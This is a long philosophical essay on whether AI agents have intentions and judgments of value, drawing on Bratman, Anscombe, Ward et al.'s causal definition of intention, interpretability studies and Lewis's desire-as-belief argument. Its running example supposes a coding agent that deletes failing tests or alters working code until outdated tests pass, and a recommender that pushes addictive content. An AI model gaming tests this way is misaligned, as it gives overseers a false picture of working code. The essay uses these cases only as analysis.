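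The man has added a commitment to his desires. The philosopher Iwan Williams, who draws on Bratman's work, described this kind of commitment in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A commitment controls what a person does, whereas someone can desire both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight without having settled what to do. It is also fairly stable, because people don't reopen a settled question without a reason. And it shapes further planning in two ways. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to work out where to go and buy tickets, and someone who intends to have lunch with a friend has to rule out leaving town that morning.

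This theory had an unusual influence on engineering. In the late 1980s Bratman worked with computer scientists on a design for software agents that have to act before they have time to consider everything, and related work produced the belief-desire-intention architecture. As Ward (2025) summarizes it in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, such a program represents its states explicitly and selects intentions, given its beliefs, in order to satisfy its desires. A typical program runs in a loop:

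1. It updates its beliefs, a store of facts about its surroundings, from the latest input.
2. It uses these beliefs and its current intentions to generate options, which engineers call desires.
3. It filters out options that conflict with its current intentions, and adopts some of the rest as new intentions.
4. It picks a plan for an intention from a library of recipes and carries out the next step.
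5. It drops intentions that it has achieved or that its beliefs rule out.

The designer also decides how firmly the program keeps its intentions. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" one also drops the intention when it believes success is impossible, and an "open-minded" one drops it if it no longer has the goal. These settings crudely reproduce the stability that Bratman saw in human intentions.

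A delivery robot with this architecture could intend to take a parcel to the third floor, refuse a second errand that would make it late, and look for the stairs when the lift is out of order. Its "desires" could just be entries in a list that a programmer wrote. So if Bratman's conditions are enough for intention, the robot intends things without anything seeming good to it. But Bratman was writing about people who deliberate by weighing reasons, and each of the two bookshops in his example had something attractive about it. The example refutes the claim that intending requires judging one option *better* than another, but it doesn't refute the claim that we intend only what seems good in some respect.

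The coding agent was not built this way. Ward and colleagues note that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as basic and don't easily include statistical learning, which makes them a poor guide to the intentions of trained networks. The agent may still behave as though it had commitments. For example, it may leave a badly named variable in another file alone because it has decided to repair the parser. But much of this commitment may depend on a plan in its notes that it rereads at each step. If someone edited the notes, the agent might follow the new plan without noticing any change of mind.

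### Action that aims at self-understanding

Velleman, who used the example of a perverse Satan to argue against the guise of the good, proposed that action has an aim other than the good. Belief has a constitutive aim, since a state that in no way aimed at truth wouldn't be a belief. Velleman argued that action has a constitutive aim too. He described it in some works as conscious control of one's behaviour and in others as understanding what one is doing.

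Velleman asks us to imagine walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly forgetting why. We would still know that we were walking, and we could keep going, but most of us would stop until we remembered. Velleman takes this to show that we want to understand what we do as we do it, and that we therefore tend to do what we can make sense of. On this view, a reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible to the agent. Hunger makes sense of going to the kitchen, and despair makes sense of smashing the plates, whether or not the person sees any good in broken plates.

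Velleman's account doesn't obviously bring value back in. He can say that an agent aims at self-understanding without thinking it good, just as a believer can aim at truth without ever thinking that truth is good. Philip Clark objects that the account, unlike the guise of the good, leaves no room to criticize people for acting on bad reasons. Suppose a man slashes a colleague's tyres out of spite, in full control of himself and knowing exactly why he is doing it. He has achieved both of Velleman's aims. We think he acted for a bad reason, but on Velleman's account we can't say that his action failed by its own standard.

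Velleman could answer that acting from spite makes it harder for a person to make sense of his life as a whole. This may be true of most people, but a man who has always thought of himself as spiteful would understand his action very well. If we want to say that he still misses the aim of action, the obvious candidate for that aim is the good.

A language model has a tendency that resembles that of Velleman's walker on Fifth Avenue. Because it is trained to continue text, its later words fit its earlier ones, so an agent that has written "next I will fix the parser" will probably go on to fix the parser. But a model continues a story about a detective in the same way, and doing so isn't an attempt to understand itself. One could test an agent by secretly inserting a strange edit into its record of its own work and asking it to go on. An agent that stopped to find out why it had made the edit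 would resemble the walker, while one that simply made up an explanation would only be keeping the text coherent.

Clark's objection also applies to the agent. An agent that deletes the failing tests, and knows it is deleting them so that no test fails, understands what it is doing just as well as one that repairs the code.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought that people know their intentional actions in a special way she called practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* adopts three criteria from the Anscombe scholar John Schwenkler. Someone who acts intentionally knows that she is doing it, knows this without observing herself, and doesn't need observation to explain why. A man drawing a robot doesn't have to watch his hand to know that he is drawing. But if he has an AI tool shade the robot's arm, he may be able to say only that the tool rendered it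 that way.

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man with a shopping list who is followed by a detective recording everything he buys. Suppose the man comes home with margarine, but "butter" is written on both his list and the detective's record. The detective should correct his record, but the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing the list. Anscombe accordingly described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", though she denied that an intention relates to an action as an ordinary cause does to its effect.

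A coding agent's stated plan can resemble either the shopper's list or the detective's. Suppose the agent writes that it will change only the parser, then finds that it has also altered a configuration file. It treats the plan like the shopper's list if it restores the file, and like the detective's if it rewrites the plan to mention both files. Since the plan stays in the text that the model reads, it can guide later edits.

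An agent that has to read its notes to learn what it is doing does not yet have knowledge of its action without observation. It is like a forgetful person reading his own diary. But that person knew what he intended when he wrote the entry, so whether the model ever has such knowledge depends largely on whether its statement, when first produced, draws on whatever will produce the action.

The evidence on this is mixed. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a research series from the AI company Anthropic, warns that models often make up claims about their own mental states because they have learned from human texts how introspective people talk, but adds that some of their reports may be genuine. Ward cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make risky decisions. Afterwards, the models could describe themselves as inclined to take risks, even though the training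 data never mentioned risk-taking, so in a thin sense they knew this without observation. But this is knowledge of a tendency, like knowing that one is impatient, whereas practical knowledge is knowledge of what one is doing now.

Zhang and Varshney go further and argue that an AI system explaining itself is always simulating giving reasons. They argue that people learn to give reasons among others who can question and accept them, and that this requires mutual recognition between conscious beings. They take for granted that machines lack consciousness, so their argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that question is open.

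The first two criteria don't concern value, but the third does if Anscombe was right. Explaining why one is acting means answering her question "Why?", and she held that the answers must end in something desirable.

### A definition in a causal model

Ward and colleagues wanted a testable definition of intention that applies to trained systems. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

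They state the idea in a *structural causal influence model*, which is a triple M = (G, F, P):

- G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. It contains a decision variable D, one or more utility variables U with numerical values, and chance variables for everything else. An arrow into D marks something that the agent knows when it decides.
- F is a set of functions that fix the value of every variable except D, given the variables it depends on.
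- P is a probability distribution over background variables outside the agent's control. One complete assignment of values to them is a *setting*, e.

A policy π is a rule that selects a decision based on what the agent knows. The model normally represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Louis's model has separate variables for his uncle and the pedestrian, so he doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian.

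The simple definition needs two adjustments. First, it must allow several outcomes to count together. Alice, for example, gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and none of these benefits would have been enough alone. Second, the definition must be relative to settings, because a spy who steers submarines into minefields intends them to go east only in settings where the mines are in the east.

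The full definition says that an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in setting e when three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables **Y** that contains **O**. For each variable in **Y** there is a set of settings, and e is in the sets that belong to the variables in **O**. Write W for all these sets of settings together.
2. There is an alternative policy π̂, from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed, such that

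E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU given **Y**_π|W].

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left-hand side is the total utility the agent expects from its policy π. The right-hand side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the settings W, the variables in **Y** were fixed at the values they would have had under π. If the alternative then does at least as well, those values were the agent's reason for preferring π. The third condition excludes side effects, such as the newsletter Alice receives after her donation.

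Their main example is a program that recommends videos. A user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5, and the program knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches if the content is addictive or matches the preference, and otherwise doesn't. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

Suppose the program always shows addictive content. The user always watches, so the expected utility is 1. A policy of always showing the genre the user dislikes has an expected utility of 0. If we hold the user's behaviour at "watches" in both settings, the bad policy also earns 1, so the inequality holds. If we hold it at "watches" in only one setting, the bad policy earns 0.5 and the inequality fails, so we need both. The program therefore intentionally causes the user to watch, whichever genre the user prefers. If we add a setting in which the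 user falls asleep with the video running, the program gets its utility whatever it does, and it doesn't intend the user to "watch" in that setting.

Suppose the only other policy available is to show people what they like, which also earns 1. The inequality then holds before we fix anything, so by the third condition the program doesn't intend the user to watch. This is a sensible answer if we are asking why it chose addictive content *rather than* what the user likes. But it means that whether a program with a given policy has an intention can depend on what else it could have done.

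The definition's second condition compares expected utilities, so it presupposes a utility function. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a path from the decision through that outcome to a utility variable, so an agent without utility variables intends nothing. In the example, the utility depends only on whether the user watches, and nothing requires watching to *seem* good to the program. Whether such utilities amount to judgments of value is a question for decision theory. Ward and colleagues don't need to answer it, because they say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action and from intentions as mental states. A defender of the guise of the good could accept all of their mathematics and still claim that acting intentionally requires something more.

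### Inferring intention from behaviour

We usually don't know what utilities a trained system has, if it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system follows in environment M. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with **Y**_π|W held fixed),

where again nothing smaller than **Y** and W would produce a change. No utilities appear here. They come back in the theorem that connects the two definitions. Behavioural intention matches the original kind if the system is *robustly optimal*, so that its policy maximizes expected utility however we alter the environment, and if it changes policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. Without that assumption, the test shows only what a system's behaviour is sensitive to. If we keep a room at 20 degrees by other means,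 the thermostat leaves the heating off, and by the bare test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as maximizing utility.

They first apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by the behavioural test getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin, so it did intend to get it. The two agents would have looked alike in the original game.

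Ward and colleagues then test GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, by adding sentences to prompts. In one test, a user says he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help. In another test, they instruct GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It drops hints about a long yellow fruit and stops when the user mentions a banana, but continues if the user mentions an apple instead. When they add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steers the user towards "monkey" first.

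One of their tests goes wrong. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Perhaps it didn't recognize what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, as Louis didn't recognize his uncle. Or perhaps the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and the same worry applies to the ambulance case. These are single conversations, and models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so they illustrate the method more than they establish what GPT-4 intended.

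The method suggests a useful experiment on the coding agent. If we make the tests pass by some other means, it will presumably stop editing. We could also tell it, truthfully, that the feature works and the tests are out of date. If it then asks whether to change the tests, its goal was probably a working feature. If it alters working code until the outdated tests pass, its goal was to make the tests pass. Neither result would show that it saw any good in its goal.

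### Looking for intentions inside language models

Williams takes the opposite approach in his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* and looks for states inside a model that do the work of intentions. He takes five marks of intention from the philosophical literature:

- An intention directs behaviour towards a result, whereas a belief is supposed to fit how things already are.
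- It can concern the next second or the next decade.
- It can be as exact as a dance step or as vague as "get a well-paid job".
- It involves commitment, in Bratman's sense.
- It guides further planning.

Williams's first candidate comes from experiments in which a model is given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old" and must complete a new pair. Eric Todd and colleagues found patterns of activity that encode the task, which they call function vectors. When they inserted the vector for "give the opposite" into a model that was processing only the word "common", it produced "rare". Williams's second candidate comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude. Asked to continue a verse that ended "had to grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and it influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it.

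Williams finds the case fairly strong for differences in distance and abstraction, and for planning, although he questions how far ahead these representations reach. He is less sure that they direct behaviour in the full sense, because a thing's function may depend on what it was selected for, and much of a model's training rewards it for predicting other people's text, not for producing its own. The case is weakest for commitment. He concludes, in the abstract on PhilPeople, that some representations are like intentions in many, "perhaps surprising", respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

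Later experiments have partly confirmed the rhyming result. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) added a vector to a model's activity at the end of one line, which changed both the rhyme in the next line and the words before it. They found such effects in models as small as a billion parameters. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that a model's state at the end of a prompt carries information about the whole response to come, including its length and, for a story, its main character. The researchers could learn more about the response from these states than from the models' own answers when asked about it, which counts against treating the states as practical knowledge.

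Planning of this kind may occur only in certain tasks. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict upcoming words in ordinary text from a model's internal states. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight words ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. This doesn't contradict the finding about whole responses, since a state can carry information about an answer's length without determining its eighth word.

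In the experiment closest to the coding agent, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. Probes that read the model's coming moves from its internal activity identified the next move 66.49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They identified all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. The reasoning that the model wrote before moving made its next few moves easier to read from its activity, but made sequences of five or more moves harder to read. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its route, but the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Maar et al. avoid this problem by changing the internal state and observing the effect.

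In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that this approach of matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile to answer the question, and that such research has to rest on behaviour. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" loosely, applying it to a model's entire internal state before it produces any text, so a model would have an intention whatever it was about to do. But relying on behaviour alone has the weakness we saw with the thermostat, and the two CoinRun agents behaved alike until someone moved the coin. The rabbit result is persuasive because it combines internal and behavioural evidence. Researchers found a state that comes before the behaviour, and the behaviour changed when they altered that state.

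None of Williams's five marks involves value, and none of these experiments tests for it. The experiments could show that "rabbit" was Claude's target from the start of the line without showing that it seemed to Claude a good way to end the line. Something in the network favoured that word over the other available rhymes, and a defender of the guise of the good will want to know whether this was an evaluation or only a stronger association with carrots.

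## What decision theory shows about utility and judgments of value

The video program discussed earlier had a utility of 1 if the user watched and 0 if not, and the definition of intention relied on those numbers. Decision theorists can derive utilities from choices alone, and choices don't show that the agent judged one outcome better than another. The program's utilities therefore don't show that it sees the user's watching as good. If utilities were judgments of value, anything with a utility function would judge some outcomes better than others, and some version of the guise of the good would hold of a great many machines. David Lewis also argued that desires can't match beliefs about goodness, even in a perfectly rational agent.

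### From choices to numbers

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get a utility function from an agent's preferences. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It applies to any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
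- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L with any third lottery to the same mixture of M with that lottery.

For such an agent there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when

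Σ P(o | L) × u(o) > Σ P(o | M) × u(o).

None of the conditions mentions goodness. They require only that the agent's preferences fit together.

Suppose the coding agent faces three possible outcomes: it breaks the program (A), a cautious patch makes most of the tests pass (B), or all the tests pass (C). It prefers C to B and B to A. By convention we set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between the patch and a risky rewrite, which leads to C with probability p and otherwise to A. If it takes the patch whenever p is below 0.6 and the rewrite whenever p is above 0.6, then u(B) = 0.6, the probability at which its choice switches. When the rewrite has an even chance of success, its expected utility is only 0.5, so the agent takes the patch.

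We could equally well have used other numbers. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number and then add the same constant to each, the new function represents the same preferences:

| Scale | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10u − 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| 10u − 5 | −5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The agent takes the patch on every scale. Since B can have a positive or a negative number, we can't infer from the sign whether the agent regards B as good or bad. Only comparisons stay the same when the scale changes. B always comes between A and C, and the difference between A and B is always one and a half times the difference between B and C.

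Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does give zero a meaning. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) explains that Jeffrey measured how much an agent would welcome the news that something is true, and gave zero to a tautology, which is no news. If our agent thinks A, B and C equally likely, its expected utility is about 0.53, so hearing that B will happen is slightly good news. If it is 90 per cent sure of C and otherwise expects B, its expected utility is 0.96, so hearing that B will happen is bad news. A positive number on Jeffrey's scale is therefore still a comparison, because it means "better than I expected".

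### Numbers an agent consults and numbers that describe it

Two different programs could make the same choices among the patch, the rewrite and other such options. One stores the numbers 0, 0.6 and 1, multiplies them by probabilities and takes the option with the highest total. The other stores only a list of the pairs of options it might meet, with the one to take marked in each pair. If the marks agree with the first program's choices, the same utility function describes the choices of both programs, though only the first uses it to choose.

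Even Quinn's man can have a utility function that assigns 1 to each radio that is on and 0 to each that is off, but the function does not help make sense of his turning them on. Researchers have also fitted utilities to language models' choices, but a good fit does not by itself show that a model uses anything like a utility to choose.

Decision theorists often write as though the agent calculates expected value. According to *Supposition and Choice*, to calculate an option's expected value, the agent should revise its beliefs to accommodate the choice of that option, and then see how good things would be. This reasonably describes a careful person, and the first program does something similar. But the program needs only a number for each outcome, and an engineer could replace 0, 0.6 and 1 with −10, −4 and 0 without changing any of its choices.

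The zero would matter if another part of the program used it. Suppose the program refuses any job whose best option scores below zero. Moving the zero could then change which jobs it accepts, so a score's sign would be informative. But a positive score would show only that the program ranks doing the job above refusing it.

### Whether "better than" is enough

The comparative version of the guise of the good requires that an agent judge x better than y whenever it wants x more. If we *define* judging x better as giving x a higher utility, this version is true of every agent the theorem covers, but only in the same empty way as Hobbes's version, because "better" would mean only that the agent prefers x.

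Tenenbaum's donor prefers the heart charity to Oxfam without judging it better. Another donor might prefer it because they judge that it does more good. The same utilities can describe both donors, but only the second makes the judgment that the comparative version requires. We therefore need evidence of the judgment as well as the preference.

An agent that really judges one thing better than another might still not satisfy the basic thesis, which requires it to see some good in what it wants. If a full disk forces the coding agent to delete either a user's photographs or her letters, it might prefer to delete the letters, judging this the lesser evil without seeing anything good in it. A defender can plausibly reply that the agent sees some good in saving the photographs. But whether it does depends on how it understands the choice. The utilities reflect only its ranking of the two deletions,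 and they would be the same if it had merely learned to delete text files first.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis defends Hume's view that only desire moves us, while our beliefs tell us how to get what we want. His opponent describes a case in which your department must choose between two job candidates. You would love to have Neiss as a colleague and want nothing to do with Meane, but you vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The opponent says that a belief about what is good has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you were also moved by a desire to hire the best candidate, which was "cold", unlike your warm desire to work with Neiss. If a coding agent has desires, they may all be cold, and Lewis's reply gives no reason to discount them for that.

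Lewis then considers whether a rational agent's desires could match its beliefs about what is good. He gave a simpler version of the argument in *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Let D(A) be how strongly the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be its credence, or degree of belief, and let G(A) be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is

(1) D(A) = P(G(A)).

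Lewis adds an assumption called invariance, that learning A doesn't change how much the agent desires A. Writing D_A for its desires after it learns A, this is

(2) D_A(A) = D(A).

The thesis has to hold after the agent learns A as well as before. By then its credence in G(A) has become P(G(A) | A), the credence it previously had in G(A) on the supposition that A is true. So (1) and (2) together imply

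(3) P(G(A) | A) = P(G(A)).

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent, so that learning one does not change the agent's credence in the other. But an agent can satisfy (3) now and violate it as soon as it learns something new.

Suppose the coding agent has started a long test run and doesn't yet know the result. Let A be "the tests pass". It is also unsure whether their passing would be good, and it gives equal credence to the four possible cases. The project has a warning light that comes on only when the tests fail and their passing would *not* be good, because then someone ought to delete them. The agent sees that the light is off. It has learned that A is true or A is good, which rules out the last case:

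| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The tests pass, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The tests fail, but passing would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The tests fail, and passing would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the agent sees the light, its credence that passing is good is 1/2, both overall and conditional on the tests passing. Afterwards, its overall credence rises to 2/3, because passing is good in two of the three remaining cases. Its conditional credence stays at 1/2, because both cases in which the tests pass are still possible.

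By (1), the agent should now desire to degree 2/3 that the tests pass. If it then learns that they have passed, (1) requires the desire to drop to 1/2, while (2) requires it to stay at 2/3. The same conflict arises whenever the agent starts with (3) satisfied, has some credence in both A and G(A), and isn't already certain that at least one of them is true. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis is false except in trivial cases.

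### Conditional beliefs and degrees of goodness

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied with a conditional version of the thesis, on which an agent desires A to the degree that it believes A is good *given that A is true*:

D(A) = P(G(A) | A).

For the coding agent this is 1/2 before it sees the light, after it sees the light, and once it learns that the tests have passed, so the conflict disappears. The change also makes sense, since someone deciding whether to want a thing usually considers how good it would be if it came about. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis split his original thesis into this conditional equation and the independence condition (3), and blamed (3). Price's version keeps the equation and doesn't need (3).

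However, Price's version still treats things as simply good or not good, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this can't be right. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain, say with credence 0.95, that saving Ann would be good, and you feel the same about Bob. It also seems reasonable to find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one, in the sense that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. But if desire matched credence, your credence that saving both would be good would have to be about 1.9, and credences can't exceed 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, your credence that saving any one of them would be good could be at most 1/6.

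Bradley and Stefánsson aim this objection at Lewis's thesis and at versions based on causal decision theory, which weighs what an act would bring about, not what it is evidence for. The objection seems to work against Price's version too, because even supposing that you save Ann, you remain almost certain that saving her would be good.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version that avoids this problem, on which a rational agent desires a thing to the degree that it *expects* good from it. Let G_i be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

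D(A) = Σ i × P(G_i | A).

If you are almost certain that saving only Ann will make the world good to degree 5 and that saving both people will make it good to degree 10, your desires to do these things will have strengths of about 5 and 10. The second desire can be twice as strong as the first even though you are equally confident in both judgments.

Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this, since they disagree only about what makes a world good. A Humean will say that people's desires ultimately make it good. Desire then matches expected goodness because goodness depends on desire, so goodness doesn't guide desire in the way that Tenenbaum and other defenders of the guise of the good have in mind.

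Bradley and Stefánsson also show that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula for desirability once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. In chess, we could rank final positions by whether the program wins and call that ranking "goodness". A program that chose moves by their chances of winning would then fit the equation, but the label "goodness" would have come from us.

### A moving target

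Hájek and Pettit reply by questioning Lewis's assumption that "A is good" stays the same proposition while the agent's credences change. On some theories of ethics, "good" works a little like "here", in that what it picks out depends on who is using it. If "it is good that the tests pass" means "I approve of the tests passing", it expresses a different proposition when a different agent says it. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the proposition can also change with an agent's state of mind. When the coding agent sees that the light is off, the proposition it has to match with its desire may change too, and if it does, Lewis's calculation no longer applies.

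Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it "too easy". If we can pick a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one in which the agent's credence happens to equal the strength of its desire, but that proposition need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar ethical theories pick the proposition in a principled way. For example, many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness *by the agent's own credences*, so the content of "this is the right act for me" changes when those credences change.

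If "good" depends on the speaker's attitudes, disagreement is harder to explain. When I call something good and you deny it, I report my approval and you report your disapproval, so we aren't strictly contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit think we can still disagree in a useful sense if we assume that our minds work alike, because a difference in approval then suggests that one of us has made a mistake. That assumption is less safe for a programmer and a language model than for two people.

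### Whether learning a thing is true should change the desire for it

The remaining option is to give up invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, for any proposition B,

D(B) × P(B) + D(not B) × P(not B) = D(T),

where T is the tautology, whose desirability stays fixed. As the agent becomes certain of B, P(not B) falls to zero, so D(B) has to approach D(T). If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, the news that you will is hardly worth having, though you would be devastated to hear the opposite. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that invariance is inconsistent with the very theory in which Lewis was working. They find a similar idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that we desire only what we don't already have. Lauria and Deonna call this the "death of desire" principle and count it among the dogmas that philosophers of desire should re-examine, so not everyone will be content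 to rely on it.

Lewis argued for invariance by considering possibilities so detailed that they include the truth about what is good. In one of them, pain is the only good, and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. Lewis says he has to value this possibility highly, whatever he thinks of pain, because it includes its own standard of value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument works only if each such possibility settles whether it would itself be good, including whether its own standard of value would be a good one to have. They see no reason why someone who believes in facts about goodness should accept that.

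Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, illustrate the point with a decathlon. If you are a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper, you will prefer a world in which athletic merit depends more on jumping. If you then learn that you will sprint well, you might prefer a world in which it depends more on sprinting. How much you value a world with a given standard of merit can therefore depend on what you expect to be true.

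Bradley and List also show that the desire-as-belief thesis and invariance can sometimes both hold. They describe each possible world by a pair (f, e), in which f gives all the non-evaluative facts and e gives all the evaluative ones, and suppose that the agent's credences multiply:

P(f, e) = P(f) × P(e).

Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then never changes the agent's beliefs about purely evaluative matters. If "A is good" is purely evaluative, (1), (2) and (3) remain true however many such facts the agent learns. Lewis's troublesome proposition, "A is true or A is good", isn't purely non-evaluative, so it isn't one of the things the agent is allowed to learn.

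This arrangement is special. In the warning light example, the coding agent's credences don't multiply in this way, because it treats an ordinary fact, whether the light is on, as evidence about what is good. Bradley and List recommend dropping invariance in such cases, and the example supports them. Seeing the light off gave the agent some reason to think that passing would be good. When it learns that the tests have passed, it can fully explain why the light is off, so that reason disappears. Its credence that passing is good should fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and if its desire falls too, that isn't a sign of irrationality.

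### What the result rules out

Bradley and List present the conflict as three claims that can't all be true: that a desire for a proposition always equals a belief about its goodness, that learning the proposition is true never changes the desire for it, and that its truth is sometimes correlated with its being good. Lewis rejects the first claim and keeps the other two. Someone who thinks that desires match beliefs about goodness can reject the second or the third instead.

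An engineer therefore couldn't build a system that always set its desire for A equal to its credence that A is good, updated its credences in the standard way on whatever it learned, and never changed a desire on learning that it had come true. But the engineer could let such desires change, or use Price's or Broome's equation. (The Ann and Bob case would still count against any design that recognized only "good" and "not good".)

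Even if Lewis's equation were true, it wouldn't show that desires *are* beliefs. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that if a bet pays a dollar when a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, its fair price in dollars equals your credence in the proposition, but that doesn't make the price a belief. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly treat the desire-as-belief thesis as a requirement of rationality, which a follower of Hume could accept while insisting that desires and beliefs are different states.

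The guise of the good is also a weaker thesis than Lewis's equation. Raz holds that an agent who acts for a reason believes there is some good in the action. This doesn't require the strength of the agent's desire for something to equal its credence that the thing is good, or the agent to want everything it believes is good. An agent can therefore meet Raz's condition even if its desires and credences change in different ways.

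The argument doesn't apply to views on which the appearance of value isn't a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes of Stampe's and Oddie's theories. When the coding agent sees that the light is off, the rules of probability require its credence that passing is good to rise to 2/3, but they don't govern how good passing *seems*. If something in the agent made passing the tests seem worthwhile, the strength of that appearance might follow the agent's credences, lag behind them or be independent of them. In any of these cases, Lewis's result would be no evidence against the appearance.

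## Where evaluation happens in the agents that are built

Two programs can make the same choices even if only one of them uses a utility function. In simple designs, an engineer can tell which one does by reading the code. So one way to look for an appearance of value in a machine is to find the part that compares its options as better or worse, and ask what the comparison is about. Some agents have no such part, and others use one only during training or rely on one outside the agent.

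### A planner with a goal test

A classical planner has a description of its starting point, a list of actions with their effects, and a goal test, which is code that returns yes or no for any possible state of the world. The planner searches through sequences of actions until it finds one that ends in a state that passes the test. For a delivery robot, the test might be whether the parcel is on the third floor. The test can't rank the states that fail by how close they are to the goal.

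Many planners also add up the cost of each step and search for the plan with the lowest total cost. These costs rank options only as routes to a goal the planner already has. If an engineer changed the test to whether the parcel is in the canal, the planner would search for the lowest-cost route to the canal. This is very close to Gosling's idea of a bare goal, because nothing in the planner favours the third floor except that it passes the test.

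### Two buttons

Other agents learn from reward. Suppose an agent can press a left button, which gives a reward of 1, or a right button, which gives 0. At the start, it has no information about either reward.

A value learner stores an estimate of the reward each button brings, and mostly presses the button with the higher estimate. After each press, it moves that button's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

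new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

The 0.1 is the step size. Both estimates start at 0. The first press of the left button raises its estimate to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. After 22 presses it is about 0.9. Pressing the right button leaves its estimate at 0, which is correct.

A policy-gradient learner adjusts only its policy, the rule that determines what it does. It keeps a score H for each button, and the scores fix how often it presses each one:

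chance of left = e^H(left) / (e^H(left) + e^H(right)).

With both scores at 0, the chance is 50 per cent. After a press, the learner changes the two scores as follows:

score of the pressed button: add 0.1 × reward × (1 − chance of pressing it)

score of the other button: subtract 0.1 × reward × (chance of pressing the other).

(Fuller versions first subtract an average of past rewards from the reward.) When the learner first presses left, the left score rises to 0.05 and the right score falls to −0.05. The scores are now 0.1 apart, so its chance of pressing left next is about 52.5 per cent. Pressing left again raises that chance to about 54.9 per cent.

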